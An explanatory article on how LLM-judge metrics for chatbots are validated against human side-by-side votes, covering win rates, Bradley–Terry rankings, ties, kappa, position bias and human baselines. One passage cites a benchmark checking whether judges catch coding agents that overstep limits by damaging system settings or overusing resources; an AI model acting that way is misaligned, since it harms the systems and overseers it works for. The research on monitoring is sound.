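# Human validation of automatic evaluation metrics for chatbots: what side-by-side studies can and cannot confirm

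## How automatic chatbot metrics are checked against people

An automatic chatbot metric scores or compares chatbots' answers without human involvement. Developers use these metrics to compare versions of a chatbot during training and to decide which version to release. Most metrics in use today are large language models (LLMs), the same kind of system that chatbots run on, instructed to grade answers. To justify relying on a metric, researchers run a validation study. They collect human judgements of a set of answers, run the metric on the same answers and report how well the two match. The human judgements usually come from a side-by-side study, in which people see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better or call a tie.

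Automatic metrics are attractive for practical reasons. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes human evaluation as generally the most reliable approach, but also as expensive, difficult to design and inconsistent, since the same rater may give different scores in different moods. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid each participant $20 to judge chatbot answers to 20 questions. A team that tests many training settings cannot run such a study for each one.

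### Metrics for answers that have no answer key

A program can mark a multiple-choice test against an answer key, but nobody can write a key for a request to plan a trip or draft a difficult email, because many different answers would be good. Several model answers are better than one, but Mehri and colleagues point out that no feasible collection covers the range of acceptable replies.

The first metrics that researchers applied to chatbots came from machine translation and automatic summarisation. They measure word overlap with a reference answer, usually one that a person wrote. The best known is BLEU. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share of runs in the chatbot's reply that also occur in the reference (P₁ to P₄). It then multiplies the geometric mean of those shares by a penalty, b, which falls below 1 when the reply is shorter than the reference. Liu, Lowe and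 colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of a speaker who suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The chatbot's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", has nine words and shares none of them:

BLEU = b × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^¼ = 1 × (0/9 × 0/8 × 0/7 × 0/6)^¼ = 0

Yet the reply makes sense. Changing "hate" to "love" in the reference produces a self-contradictory reply that scores 0.66.

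For other metrics, researchers collect people's scores for many answers and train a model to predict the score of a new one. Mehri and colleagues list several, including ADEM, an early neural network that predicts the quality of a reply, and BLEURT, a pre-trained language model trained further on human scores. Zheng and colleagues used votes instead, training Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, on 20,000 side-by-side votes to predict which of two answers a user would prefer or whether the user would call a tie. All these metrics require human judgments and reflect the preferences of the people who gave them.

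An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two. It needs no reference answer and no prior training on ratings. Zheng and colleagues had reason to expect it to work anyway, because developers had often already trained strong models such as GPT-4 on human preferences. In their standard prompt, they tell the judge to be impartial and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also tell it not to favour an answer for its position or length, and to give a short explanation before its verdict.

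In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score from 1 to 10. This takes fewer judgments when there are many chatbots, since twenty chatbots form 190 pairs but need only twenty sets of scores. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the developer changes the judge model. For mathematics and similar questions that have a correct solution, the developer can add one to the prompt as a reference.

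### How a side-by-side study works

The best-known side-by-side study is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website that has run continuously since the research organisation LMSYS opened it in 2023. Anyone can question two chatbots at once and vote on their answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI laboratory uses its leaderboard, and its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Specialised platforms use the same format for code completion, questions about scientific literature and, with *DSArena* (2026), whole data analyses that end in a report. Smaller studies with recruited raters follow much the same steps.

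Researchers can start with a fixed list of prompts, such as the 80 two-part questions Zheng and colleagues wrote for MT-Bench, or let users ask whatever they like. With a fixed list, every chatbot answers the same questions, and several people can judge the same pair of answers. Users' own prompts are more varied. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, sorted the site's prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest of which held only about 1% of the prompts.

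It takes more votes to tell two chatbots apart when they are close in quality, so Arena shows some pairs more often than others. Chiang and colleagues tested a rule that picks whichever pair will reduce the statistical uncertainty most. In a simulation based on past votes, estimating the chatbots' win rates to a given precision took 4,400 votes with this rule and 6,800 with random pairs.

Raters must not know which chatbot wrote which answer, or its reputation may influence their vote. Arena shows the names only after the vote. Answers sometimes reveal which chatbot wrote them, so Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes on anonymous chatbots count towards the ranking, and that the site draws a new pair after each vote.

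The order of the answers also needs care, because people can favour an option for its position. Zheng and colleagues found the same tendency in LLM judges. Randomising which answer appears on the left prevents this bias from favouring either chatbot on average, although position may still affect individual verdicts.

Studies differ in how they instruct raters. Zheng and colleagues gave theirs nearly the same instructions, including the criteria, as they gave the LLM judge. Arena users simply vote for the answer they prefer. Chiang and colleagues explain that it is hard to get so many people to follow a consistent marking scheme, which is also why they ask for a comparison rather than a score.

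Later evidence supports that choice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of chatbots whose versions had not changed. Arena users can vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". In fourteen pairs that users judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Over 2024, however, the stronger chatbot's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Users had become harder to satisfy but had not changed their minds about which chatbot was better.

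With a tie button, raters don't have to invent a preference, but they can also use it to avoid a difficult choice, and Zheng and colleagues told their raters to use it sparingly. Researchers must also decide whether "both are bad" counts as a tie. It does in the data Zheng and colleagues used to train Vicuna, even though two useless answers are a different result from two excellent ones.

With a fixed list of prompts, researchers can collect several votes on each pair of answers and combine them into one label, for instance by majority. On Arena, a conversation normally gets one vote, from the person who started it. To check the quality of these votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the conversations without knowing the chatbots' names. They instructed the students to look up facts, and each judgement took three to five minutes.

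### From votes to a ranking

If people compare chatbots A and B 100 times and choose A 60 times, B 20 times and a tie 20 times, A's win rate without the ties is 60/80, or 75%. If each tie counts as half a win for each chatbot, it is 70%. Both figures are legitimate, so researchers have to state which one they report.

Win rates are enough for two chatbots. With dozens, some pairs meet often and others never, and a chatbot may look strong only because it met weak opponents. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. It gives every chatbot a positive strength π and assumes that

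P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

In the example, with ties as half-wins, strengths of 7 for A and 3 for B reproduce the result exactly, since 7/(7 + 3) = 0.7. Strengths of 70 and 30 would do just as well. Only the ratio matters or, if ξ stands for the logarithm of the strength, only the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B))

Here the difference is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. On the Elo scale used in chess, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, A leads by 147 points. Leaving out the ties would increase the lead to 191 points.

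Suppose a chatbot C loses to B in 60% of their meetings. B's strength is 3, so C's must be 2, and the model predicts that A would beat C in 7/9 of their meetings, or 78%, even if the two have never met. Real votes rarely match any set of strengths exactly, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Sorting the chatbots by strength gives the ranking. The method assumes that one number per chatbot is enough, so it cannot reproduce a pattern in which A tends to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A.

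Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts a player's score after every game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that Arena switched to Bradley–Terry because a fixed version of a chatbot does not improve with practice, so the order of the votes should not matter, and because the new ratings were more stable. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) consider this too simple, and in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* they estimate the probability of a tie separately. Older models that do this use a single setting, for all pairs of chatbots, for how readily voters call a tie. On Arena's data, their estimates of how often ties occur were off by more than 10%. Letting the setting vary from pair to pair removed nearly all of the error.

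Each rating has a margin of error. In a sample ranking from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the program behind the leaderboard, the top chatbot scores 1124, with a 95% confidence interval from 1118 to 1131. The next two score 1098 and 1093, and their intervals overlap, so the votes don't show which of them is better. The leader's 26-point lead over the runner-up is statistically reliable, but it corresponds to winning only about 54% of the votes between the two. Arena now publishes a rank spread beside each chatbot's rank, which gives the best and worst positions compatible with the intervals.

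### The comparison with the metric, and the argument built on it

To validate a metric, researchers run it on answers that people have already judged. Its output must be in the same form as the votes. If a metric scores one answer at a time, the answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores count as a tie. With a pairwise LLM judge, Zheng and colleagues ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Otherwise they recorded a tie.

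The researchers then count how often the metric's verdict matches the raters'. If the verdicts match on 80 of 100 pairs, the agreement rate is 80%. The researchers can also rank the chatbots by the metric's verdicts, using the same calculation they used for the votes, and check whether the order is the same.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, ties aside, and called LLM judges a "promising alternative to traditional human evaluations". A good deal has to be true for the one to follow from the other. Written out, the argument for putting a metric in the place of people runs as follows:

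1. The metric's verdicts match raters' votes on a sample.
2. The votes measure the quality of interest.
3. The sample resembles the cases where developers will use the metric.
4. The match survives the use of the metric to choose or train chatbots.

Therefore the metric may stand in for people.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer who needs accurate answers learns little from a metric that closely matches people's votes if those people voted for a pleasant tone. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the votes they collected combine accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict and largely leave out safety.

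Premise 3 can fail even if the votes measure the right thing. Chiang and colleagues expect Arena's users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and caution that prompts from a chat website may differ from those in commercial or specialist use. A metric that does well on the website's prompts may do worse on commercial or specialist ones.

Premise 4 concerns what happens after the study, when developers select or train chatbots for a high score, which changes the answers. Some of the new answers may score well even though people don't like them, and the original sample cannot include these because it was collected before they were written.

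Mehri and colleagues want metrics to supplement human evaluation, not replace it. The argument for replacing it depends on all four premises, and a validation study tests only the first.

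## What an agreement rate counts

Premise 1 of the validation argument, that a metric's verdicts match people's, usually rests on an agreement rate, which is the share of verdicts that match. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 13 studies that measured this rate between LLM judges and experts. The rates ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

An agreement rate of 83% may not mean the same thing in two studies, because the rate depends on how researchers treat ties and how hard the comparisons are. Zheng and colleagues published their 2023 results in enough detail to show how large these effects can be.

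### The MT-Bench and Arena votes

MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, reasoning, coding and the humanities. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered all 80 questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B.

Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people to compare the answers. Most were graduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts because they were more skilled than typical crowd workers. Each person judged answers to at least 20 questions, voting once on the first answers and again after the follow-up. Together they cast about 3,000 votes. They could skip up to five questions and look at a reference solution for some mathematics and reasoning questions.

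When labellers' votes differed from GPT-4's verdict, they saw GPT-4's explanation and judged whether it was reasonable. They found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. A mismatch is therefore not always an error by the metric, although some labellers may have given up a sound vote because the explanation was fluent.

For Arena, the researchers drew 3,000 votes at random from the roughly 30,000 the site collected in its first month. The sampled votes covered nine chatbots and came from 2,114 internet addresses, and each was based on a single question and answer.

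When several people compared the same pair of answers, the agreement rate is the probability that the automatic judge matches a randomly chosen person from that group. If two people vote for A and one for B, a judge that chooses A scores 2/3 on that pair.

### Ties

On the first-turn answers of MT-Bench, GPT-4 matched the labellers on 66% of 1,343 comparisons. This rate includes ties, and verdicts that depended on the order of the answers were counted as ties. Zheng and colleagues also calculated the rate for only the 859 comparisons in which both GPT-4 and the labeller picked a winner, and it was 85%. Both percentages were the same for the second-turn answers.

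| Judge | Votes | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, comparing pairs | MT-Bench, first turn | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 |
| GPT-4, scoring single answers | MT-Bench, first turn | 60% of 1,280 | 85% of 739 |
| Claude, comparing pairs | MT-Bench, first turn | 54% of 1,341 | 85% of 648 |
| GPT-4, comparing pairs | Arena | 64% of 3,066 | 87% of 1,944 |
| GPT-4, scoring single answers | Arena | 60% of 2,968 | 85% of 1,761 |
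| GPT-3.5, comparing pairs | Arena | 54% of 3,061 | 83% of 1,567 |
| Claude, comparing pairs | Arena | 53% of 3,062 | 84% of 1,475 |

Leaving out ties removed 484 of GPT-4's first-turn comparisons, more than a third of them. The percentages imply that GPT-4 and the labeller both called a tie in only about a third of those 484, while in the rest one called a tie and the other picked a winner. So GPT-4 was good at picking the same winner as a person but much worse at recognising when a person would see no difference.

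The tie-free rate also makes a judge that rarely reaches a firm verdict look better. On Arena's votes, Claude was 11 points behind GPT-4 with ties included and only 3 points behind without them. Claude's tie-free rate of 84% covers fewer than half of the comparisons, because it excludes those where the voter called a tie or Claude gave no verdict that held in both orders.

Whether the rate should include ties depends on the decision. A developer who only wants to know the winner among clearly different answers can leave ties out, but one who wants to know whether a new version differs from the old one needs to count them, because "no difference" is a possible result. Ties are also most common where chatbots are hardest to tell apart. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that the median share of ties rose to 21.1% among the most closely matched pairs, and for this reason it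 describes its own results without ties as optimistic.

Some researchers now report agreement rates both with and without ties. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of a system for emotional support, LLM judges from three developers compared the system with its competitors. Any two of the judges gave the same verdict on 66% to 76% of comparisons when ties were counted and on 82% to 91% when they were excluded. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, also reports how often each of eight judges calls a tie, because large differences in the use of ties change the agreement rate even after a correction for chance.

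### Correcting for guessing

A judge that picks at random between A, B and a tie will match a person on a third of comparisons. If A and B are the only options, it will match on half. The 66% and the 85% therefore start from different baselines. To put them on one scale, subtract the guessing rate from the agreement rate and divide by the most that a judge could gain over guessing:

with ties: (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.49

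without ties: (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

On this scale, 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 scored about 0.5 when ties counted and 0.7 when they did not. The gap remains after correcting for guessing, so it isn't simply due to two options being easier to guess than three.

This calculation assumes that a guesser would use every option equally often. Real judges and raters have habits, and two of them may match often just because both favour the same option. Cohen's kappa, written κ, takes the habits into account:

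κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate to expect by chance, given how often each side uses each verdict. Suppose that in 100 comparisons people choose the first answer 40 times, the second 40 times and a tie 20 times, while the judge's counts are 50, 40 and 10. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would choose the first answer in 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, of comparisons. Both would choose the second in 16% and a tie in 2%, so p_e is 0.38. If they in fact agree on 69 comparisons,

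κ = (0.69 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.50

A negative kappa means that the two raters agree less often than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can handle more than two raters and ordered scales such as scores from 1 to 10.

Researchers still test new judges on the MT-Bench votes. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models released between 2024 and early 2026. The models' agreement rates ranged from 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement and recommend that developers treat kappa as the main figure.

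Chance cannot explain the whole gap, however. Correcting an agreement rate of 85% for one-in-three guessing gives 0.78, not 0.5. Ties are the more likely cause, since this study's agreement rate excludes comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them. With one-in-three guessing, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to an agreement rate of about 65%, almost the same as GPT-4's rate in 2023 with ties included. Readers who see a high agreement rate beside a low kappa should check that both cover the same comparisons.

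### The order of the answers

Many of the ties in the 2023 study came from judges that changed their verdict when the answers swapped places. Researchers measure this by counting how often the verdict stays the same after a swap. Zheng and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, so that the two answers were very similar. As judges, GPT-4 kept the same verdict after the swap in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude in 23.8%.

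GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first in 30% of cases and whichever came second in 5%. Claude favoured the first answer in 75%, partly because the prompt called it "Assistant A" and the other "Assistant B". When the researchers changed these names, Claude's consistency rose to 56.2% and its remaining bias shifted towards the second position.

The order of the answers matters less when they differ more in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 67.5% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude, 73.8% with Vicuna-13B and 98.8% with LLaMA-13B. Consistency also varied by subject. It was 86% on mathematics and coding questions, 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities.

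Consistency is easier to improve than agreement with people. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with the labellers stayed about the same. The examples also made each call four times as expensive, so Zheng and colleagues kept the shorter prompt. A judge can be consistently wrong, as GPT-4 sometimes was on mathematics questions. It accepted mistakes in the answers it was judging, even on problems it could solve when asked separately.

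Newer judges depend less on order, but it still affects their verdicts. Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers for 16 of their judges. The median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, when both answers came from the same chatbot.

Running the same prompt again does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, which means that it almost always repeated its verdict. Yet it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared equally often in both.

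### Easy and hard pairs

LLaMA-13B was not trained as a chat assistant. Asked for three examples of how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life, it mostly repeated that the purchases increase the money supply. Almost any judge can pick the better answer when the other comes from a model this weak.

Zheng and colleagues calculated GPT-4's agreement with people separately for each pair of chatbots, leaving out ties. Agreement was about 70% for pairs with similar win rates and rose to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. The overall rate is an average over these pairs, so it depends on which chatbots the researchers included.

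Take a hypothetical judge that agrees with people on 97% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. If 70% of the sample is easy, its agreement rate is

0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 60% = 86%

If only 10% is easy, the rate falls to

0.1 × 97% + 0.9 × 60% = 64%

The judge is equally good in both studies, but someone who saw only the two totals might conclude that one judge was excellent and the other barely useful.

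Developers mostly compare chatbots that are close in quality. Two versions from the same month are likely to be much closer than GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B were, so the relevant figure from the 2023 study is the 70% agreement for closely matched chatbots, not the 85% average. Corrected for guessing, 70% is only 0.40, and that figure still excludes ties.

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that low overall agreement can make a capable judge look poor, because most disagreements involve texts or systems that are close in rank, and confusing two neighbours does little damage to a long ranking. In a simulation and in two collections of texts that people had rated, the usual agreement and consistency figures were only weakly related to how accurately a judge ranked the whole set. They recommend reporting results by the size of the gap in rank. This would also help a developer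 choosing between two closely ranked systems, who needs to know how often the judge errs on close pairs.

### Lopsided samples

If people nearly always prefer one system, a judge can match them by nearly always choosing it too. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans. For each of 100 research goals, three experts compared its plan with the untrained version's, and they preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgements.

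GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts' majority verdict on 75.3% of the goals and Gemini-2.5-Pro on 73.9%. Their kappas were much further apart, at 0.44 and 0.27. In separate automated comparisons of the two models being judged, GPT-5 chose the trained model 62% of the time and Gemini 80%. A judge that picks the experts' usual favourite more often will match them more often by chance, and kappa corrects for this.

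However, the kappas don't establish that GPT-5 was the better judge, because their margins of error were about 0.20 and 0.23 and the ranges overlap widely. With 100 goals, the study can show that nearly equal agreement rates may hide a difference, but not how large that difference is.

The result was more extreme when the question was only how well each plan met the stated requirements. Claude-4-Sonnet agreed with the experts on 78.0% of the goals, but its kappa was −0.09. The experts favoured the trained model on this question in 77.1% of their judgements, so a judge could have reached a similar agreement rate by always choosing the trained model, without reading the plans.

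### Rare categories

Some validation studies check labels such as "harmful" or "refusal" instead of preferences. If the category of most interest is rare, as it may be, the agreement rate barely measures how well a judge detects it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful. A judge that never flags anything agrees with people on 99% of the answers. A judge that finds 9 of the 10 harmful answers but also flags 40 harmless ones agrees on only 95.9%, although it is far more useful for finding harm.

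Kappa ranks these two judges correctly, giving 0 to the one that never flags anything and 0.29 to the other. The second judge scores only 0.29, even though it catches nine harmful answers in ten, because 40 of its 49 flags are false alarms. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends a different measure, the average of the share of harmful answers flagged and the share of harmless answers passed. The useful judge then scores 93%, and the one that never flags anything scores 50%. This measure treats the human labels as correct, which is reasonable if experts have checked them carefully but harder to justify for votes on which of two poems is better.

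Kappa is also unstable when there are very few cases. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested whether LLM judges could spot coding agents that overstep their limits. The kappa between Gemini-3-Flash and human labellers was 0.85 for violations that involved reading files. Despite high raw agreement, it was −0.01 for damage to the system's settings and −0.02 for overuse of its resources, both of which rarely occurred.

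For example, if a person and a judge each flag two sessions out of 100, but not the same two, they agree on 96% and kappa is −0.02. If they flag one session in common, they agree on 98% and kappa rises to 0.49. No summary figure is reliable with only two cases, so researchers need to report the counts or collect more examples of the rare category.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did report the counts. They used an LLM judge, with other models settling unclear cases, to sort more than two million chatbot responses into six types. One person then labelled 105 responses without seeing the automated labels. The two sets of labels matched on 72 responses, or 68.6%, with a kappa of 0.56. By the type the person had chosen, the matches were:

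| Person's label | Responses | Same automated label |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 38 | 35 |
| Refusal | 21 | 18 |
| Clarification | 15 | 14 |
| Safe help | 27 | 5 |
| Source isolation | 4 | 0 |

"Safe help" means limited help where full compliance would be unsafe, such as declining a harmful request but offering a safe alternative. "Source isolation" means treating instructions inside quoted text or documents as material to read, not as commands. The person did not label any case as the sixth type, which concerns conflicting instructions. The labels matched in 67 of the 74 cases (91%) of compliance, refusal and clarification combined. A sample with few examples of safe help would therefore have made the automated labels look very reliable.

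The person was not always right either. The judge labelled 22 safe-help responses differently, 15 of them as "compliance". Gupta and Tanwisuth reread those 15 and found that seven gave information without any refusal or limit, so the person's label was doubtful. Five declined part of a request and offered something else, as the definition requires. The other three were hard to classify without the user's request, which neither the person nor the judge had seen. A low match rate shows that a category is unreliable, but only a closer reading can show whether the judge, the person or the definition caused the disagreement.

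Errors in a rare category matter most when the metric is meant only to find that category. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, asked whether LLMs could check the items of a grammar test. Each item has two sentences, and the test's makers marked one as acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English items. On 19 items, at most half of the judges chose the marked sentence, which may mean that the item is faulty or that speakers differ.

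Three LLMs chose the more natural sentence in each pair. They agreed with the majority of people on 93.7% to 95.3% of the items, while panels of five people agreed with the majority of the remaining raters on 93.4%. But the LLMs identified only 9% to 20% of the disputed items, compared with 47% for a single person. Approving every item would have matched the majority on about 95% of items without identifying any disputed ones. The exact shares are uncertain because there were only 19 disputed items.

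Tang and Qu also found that the LLMs' mistakes were not random. They gave the English test and a larger one in Quebec French to ten small open language models. Then they removed every item that failed a check in which Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each sentence separately. The models' average score rose by 5.6 percentage points, whereas removing the same number of items at random left it unchanged. People had judged many of the removed items to be sound, and the models tended to get those items wrong.

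## Comparing a metric's agreement with agreement among people

People do not always agree with one another, so no judge can agree with all of them on every comparison. Researchers therefore compare a metric's agreement rate with a human baseline, the rate at which a person agrees with other people on the same items. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 had reached "the same level of agreement between humans".

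An automatic judge looks like a fair substitute for one more human rater if it agrees with people as often as that rater would and the developer would accept that rater's verdicts. This reasoning holds only if both agreement rates cover the same items and measure the same kind of agreement, and if people agree with each other often enough for their rate to be worth matching.

### GPT-4's 85% and the labellers' 81%

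On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with the labellers more often than they agreed with one another in three of four comparisons:

| Answers | GPT-4 with a labeller | Labeller with another labeller |
|---|---|---|
| First turn, ties left out | 85% of 859 | 81% of 479 |
| Second turn, ties left out | 85% of 864 | 82% of 474 |
| First turn, ties included | 66% of 1,343 | 63% of 721 |
| Second turn, ties included | 66% of 1,325 | 67% of 707 |

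People usually cite the first row, and Zheng and colleagues describe GPT-4's 85% agreement with humans as even higher than the 81% among humans. But the two rates come from different subsets. The 81% covers only answers that at least two people judged, and only votes in which both picked a winner. The 85% includes answers that only one person judged, but it leaves out every pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. The rate among humans has no such filter, because the labellers did not judge each pair in both orders.

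The gap is also small for samples of this size. If every vote were independent, its 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/859 + 0.81 × 0.19/479) = 0.042

A 4-point lead with a margin of error of about 4 points could be close to zero or as large as 8. The true margin of error is probably wider, because the same people, questions and chatbots recur throughout the data. The table shows at most that, for these six chatbots, GPT-4 matched a labeller about as often as another labeller did.

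In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues concede that their figure for agreement among labellers may be too low. If three people vote A, A and B, a judge that votes A scores 2/3, but only one of the three pairs of people agrees, a rate of 1/3. The comparison is still fair to people because, averaged over many items, a fourth person from the same group would agree with the three as often as they agree with one another. A judge can exceed that rate only by siding with the majority more often than a person does.

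The same appendix also compares individual labellers and GPT-4 with the majority vote. This time the labellers score higher, matching the majority 90% of the time to GPT-4's 85%. But the majority apparently includes the labeller's own vote, which makes it easier to match. If two people judged each pair and a split vote counted as half a match, an 81% agreement rate between them would become a 90.5% match with the majority (0.81 + 0.19/2), based on the same votes.

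### The advantage of a pooled label

Many validation studies compare the judge with a pooled label, which is the majority, median or mean of several people's verdicts. Pooling cancels some individual mistakes, so a pooled label is easier to match than a single person's vote.

Suppose that each rater picks the better of two answers 85% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

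0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%

The majority of three such raters is right more often than any one of them:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 93.9%

A fourth rater, no better than the others, matches this majority in

0.85 × 0.939 + 0.15 × 0.061 = 81%

of cases. Now put an LLM judge with the same 85% accuracy in the fourth rater's place. A study that reports "judge with majority, 81%; people with one another, 74.5%" makes the judge look better than people, although it is exactly as good as one of them. With a panel of five, the judge's figure rises to 83% and the human figure stays where it is.

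Researchers can also bias the comparison against the judge by comparing each of the three raters with a majority that includes that rater's own vote. The human figure is then 87%, because a rater differs from the majority only when both other raters disagree with them, and the same judge appears worse than people. For a fair baseline, researchers must compare each person with a panel that excludes that person, as they do the judge.

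### A matched baseline

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, built a baseline of this kind and applied it to three earlier validation studies in software engineering. They measured how well each rater's scores matched the median of the other raters' scores, then combined the results. This gives a figure for human agreement that can be compared with the judge's agreement with the full panel's median.

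None of the three studies used chatbot conversations. In the first, three people rated each of 1,163 summaries of computer code. In the second, six people rated 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers record what they changed and why. In the third, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. He and colleagues took the judge that had originally done best in each study, which was GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. All figures below are Krippendorff's alphas, which correct for chance agreement.

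| What people rated | Judge with the panel's median | Raters with one another | Held-out rater with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
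| Commit messages: what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The choice of baseline changes the result in two rows. GPT-4 seems to beat people at judging how well a commit message explains the reason for a change, and Mistral Large seems to beat them at judging readability, but both score below the held-out rater. The shortfall is only 0.03 for the commit messages and is not statistically significant for readability, so these rows are stronger evidence that the judge is not ahead of people than that people are ahead of the judge. The baseline changes much less for the code summaries, because holding out one of three raters leaves only two to form the median.

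He and colleagues also tested five newer judges. Three were single models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and two were methods that combine the verdicts of several LLM agents. Each of the five agreed with the panel's median more closely than the original judge did in at most four of the nine rows. But CodeVisionary, one of the multi-agent methods, reached 0.52 on readability, compared with 0.40 for a held-out rater.

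The same method can be used for chatbots if several people have judged each item and the researchers have kept their individual verdicts, though the sizes of these gaps may be different.

### Items on which people disagree

An overall figure also combines items that people agree on and items that they don't. All six raters gave the same score for the explained reason on only 21% of the commit messages, and on half of the messages their scores were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4.

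Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, had already argued that a single correlation with human labels can hide this variation. They grouped items by how much people agreed and measured the automatic metric's agreement with the human labels within each group. They found that a metric can match the majority label on disputed items more closely than people match one another. They still treated the pooled label as the right answer in every group, so their analysis could not show how closely a single person would have matched it.

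He and colleagues added that comparison, and part of GPT-4's apparent lead disappeared. On the commit messages with the most disputed reasons, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. A held-out rater scored 0.57, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 kept a small but statistically significant lead when the researchers compared it with individual raters instead of the median.

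Choosing items because people disagreed on them creates a second distortion, which a matched baseline cannot remove. If a researcher keeps only the pairs of answers on which two raters picked different winners, the raters' agreement on those pairs is 0% because of the selection. A coin toss would match each rater half the time, so it would seem to agree with people better than they agree with each other.

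To measure this effect on the code summaries, He and colleagues put one human rater in the judge's place and used the other two to decide which items were disputed. When they scored summaries for content, that rater appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 on the Java summaries and 0.39 on the Python ones. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same items was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. Its lead is no evidence of superhuman judgement, since an ordinary rater gets a larger one from the selection alone.

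The panel had six raters, so the researchers used three to decide which commit messages were disputed and the other three to supply the baseline. With this split, GPT-4's lead on disputed reasons shrank to 0.03.

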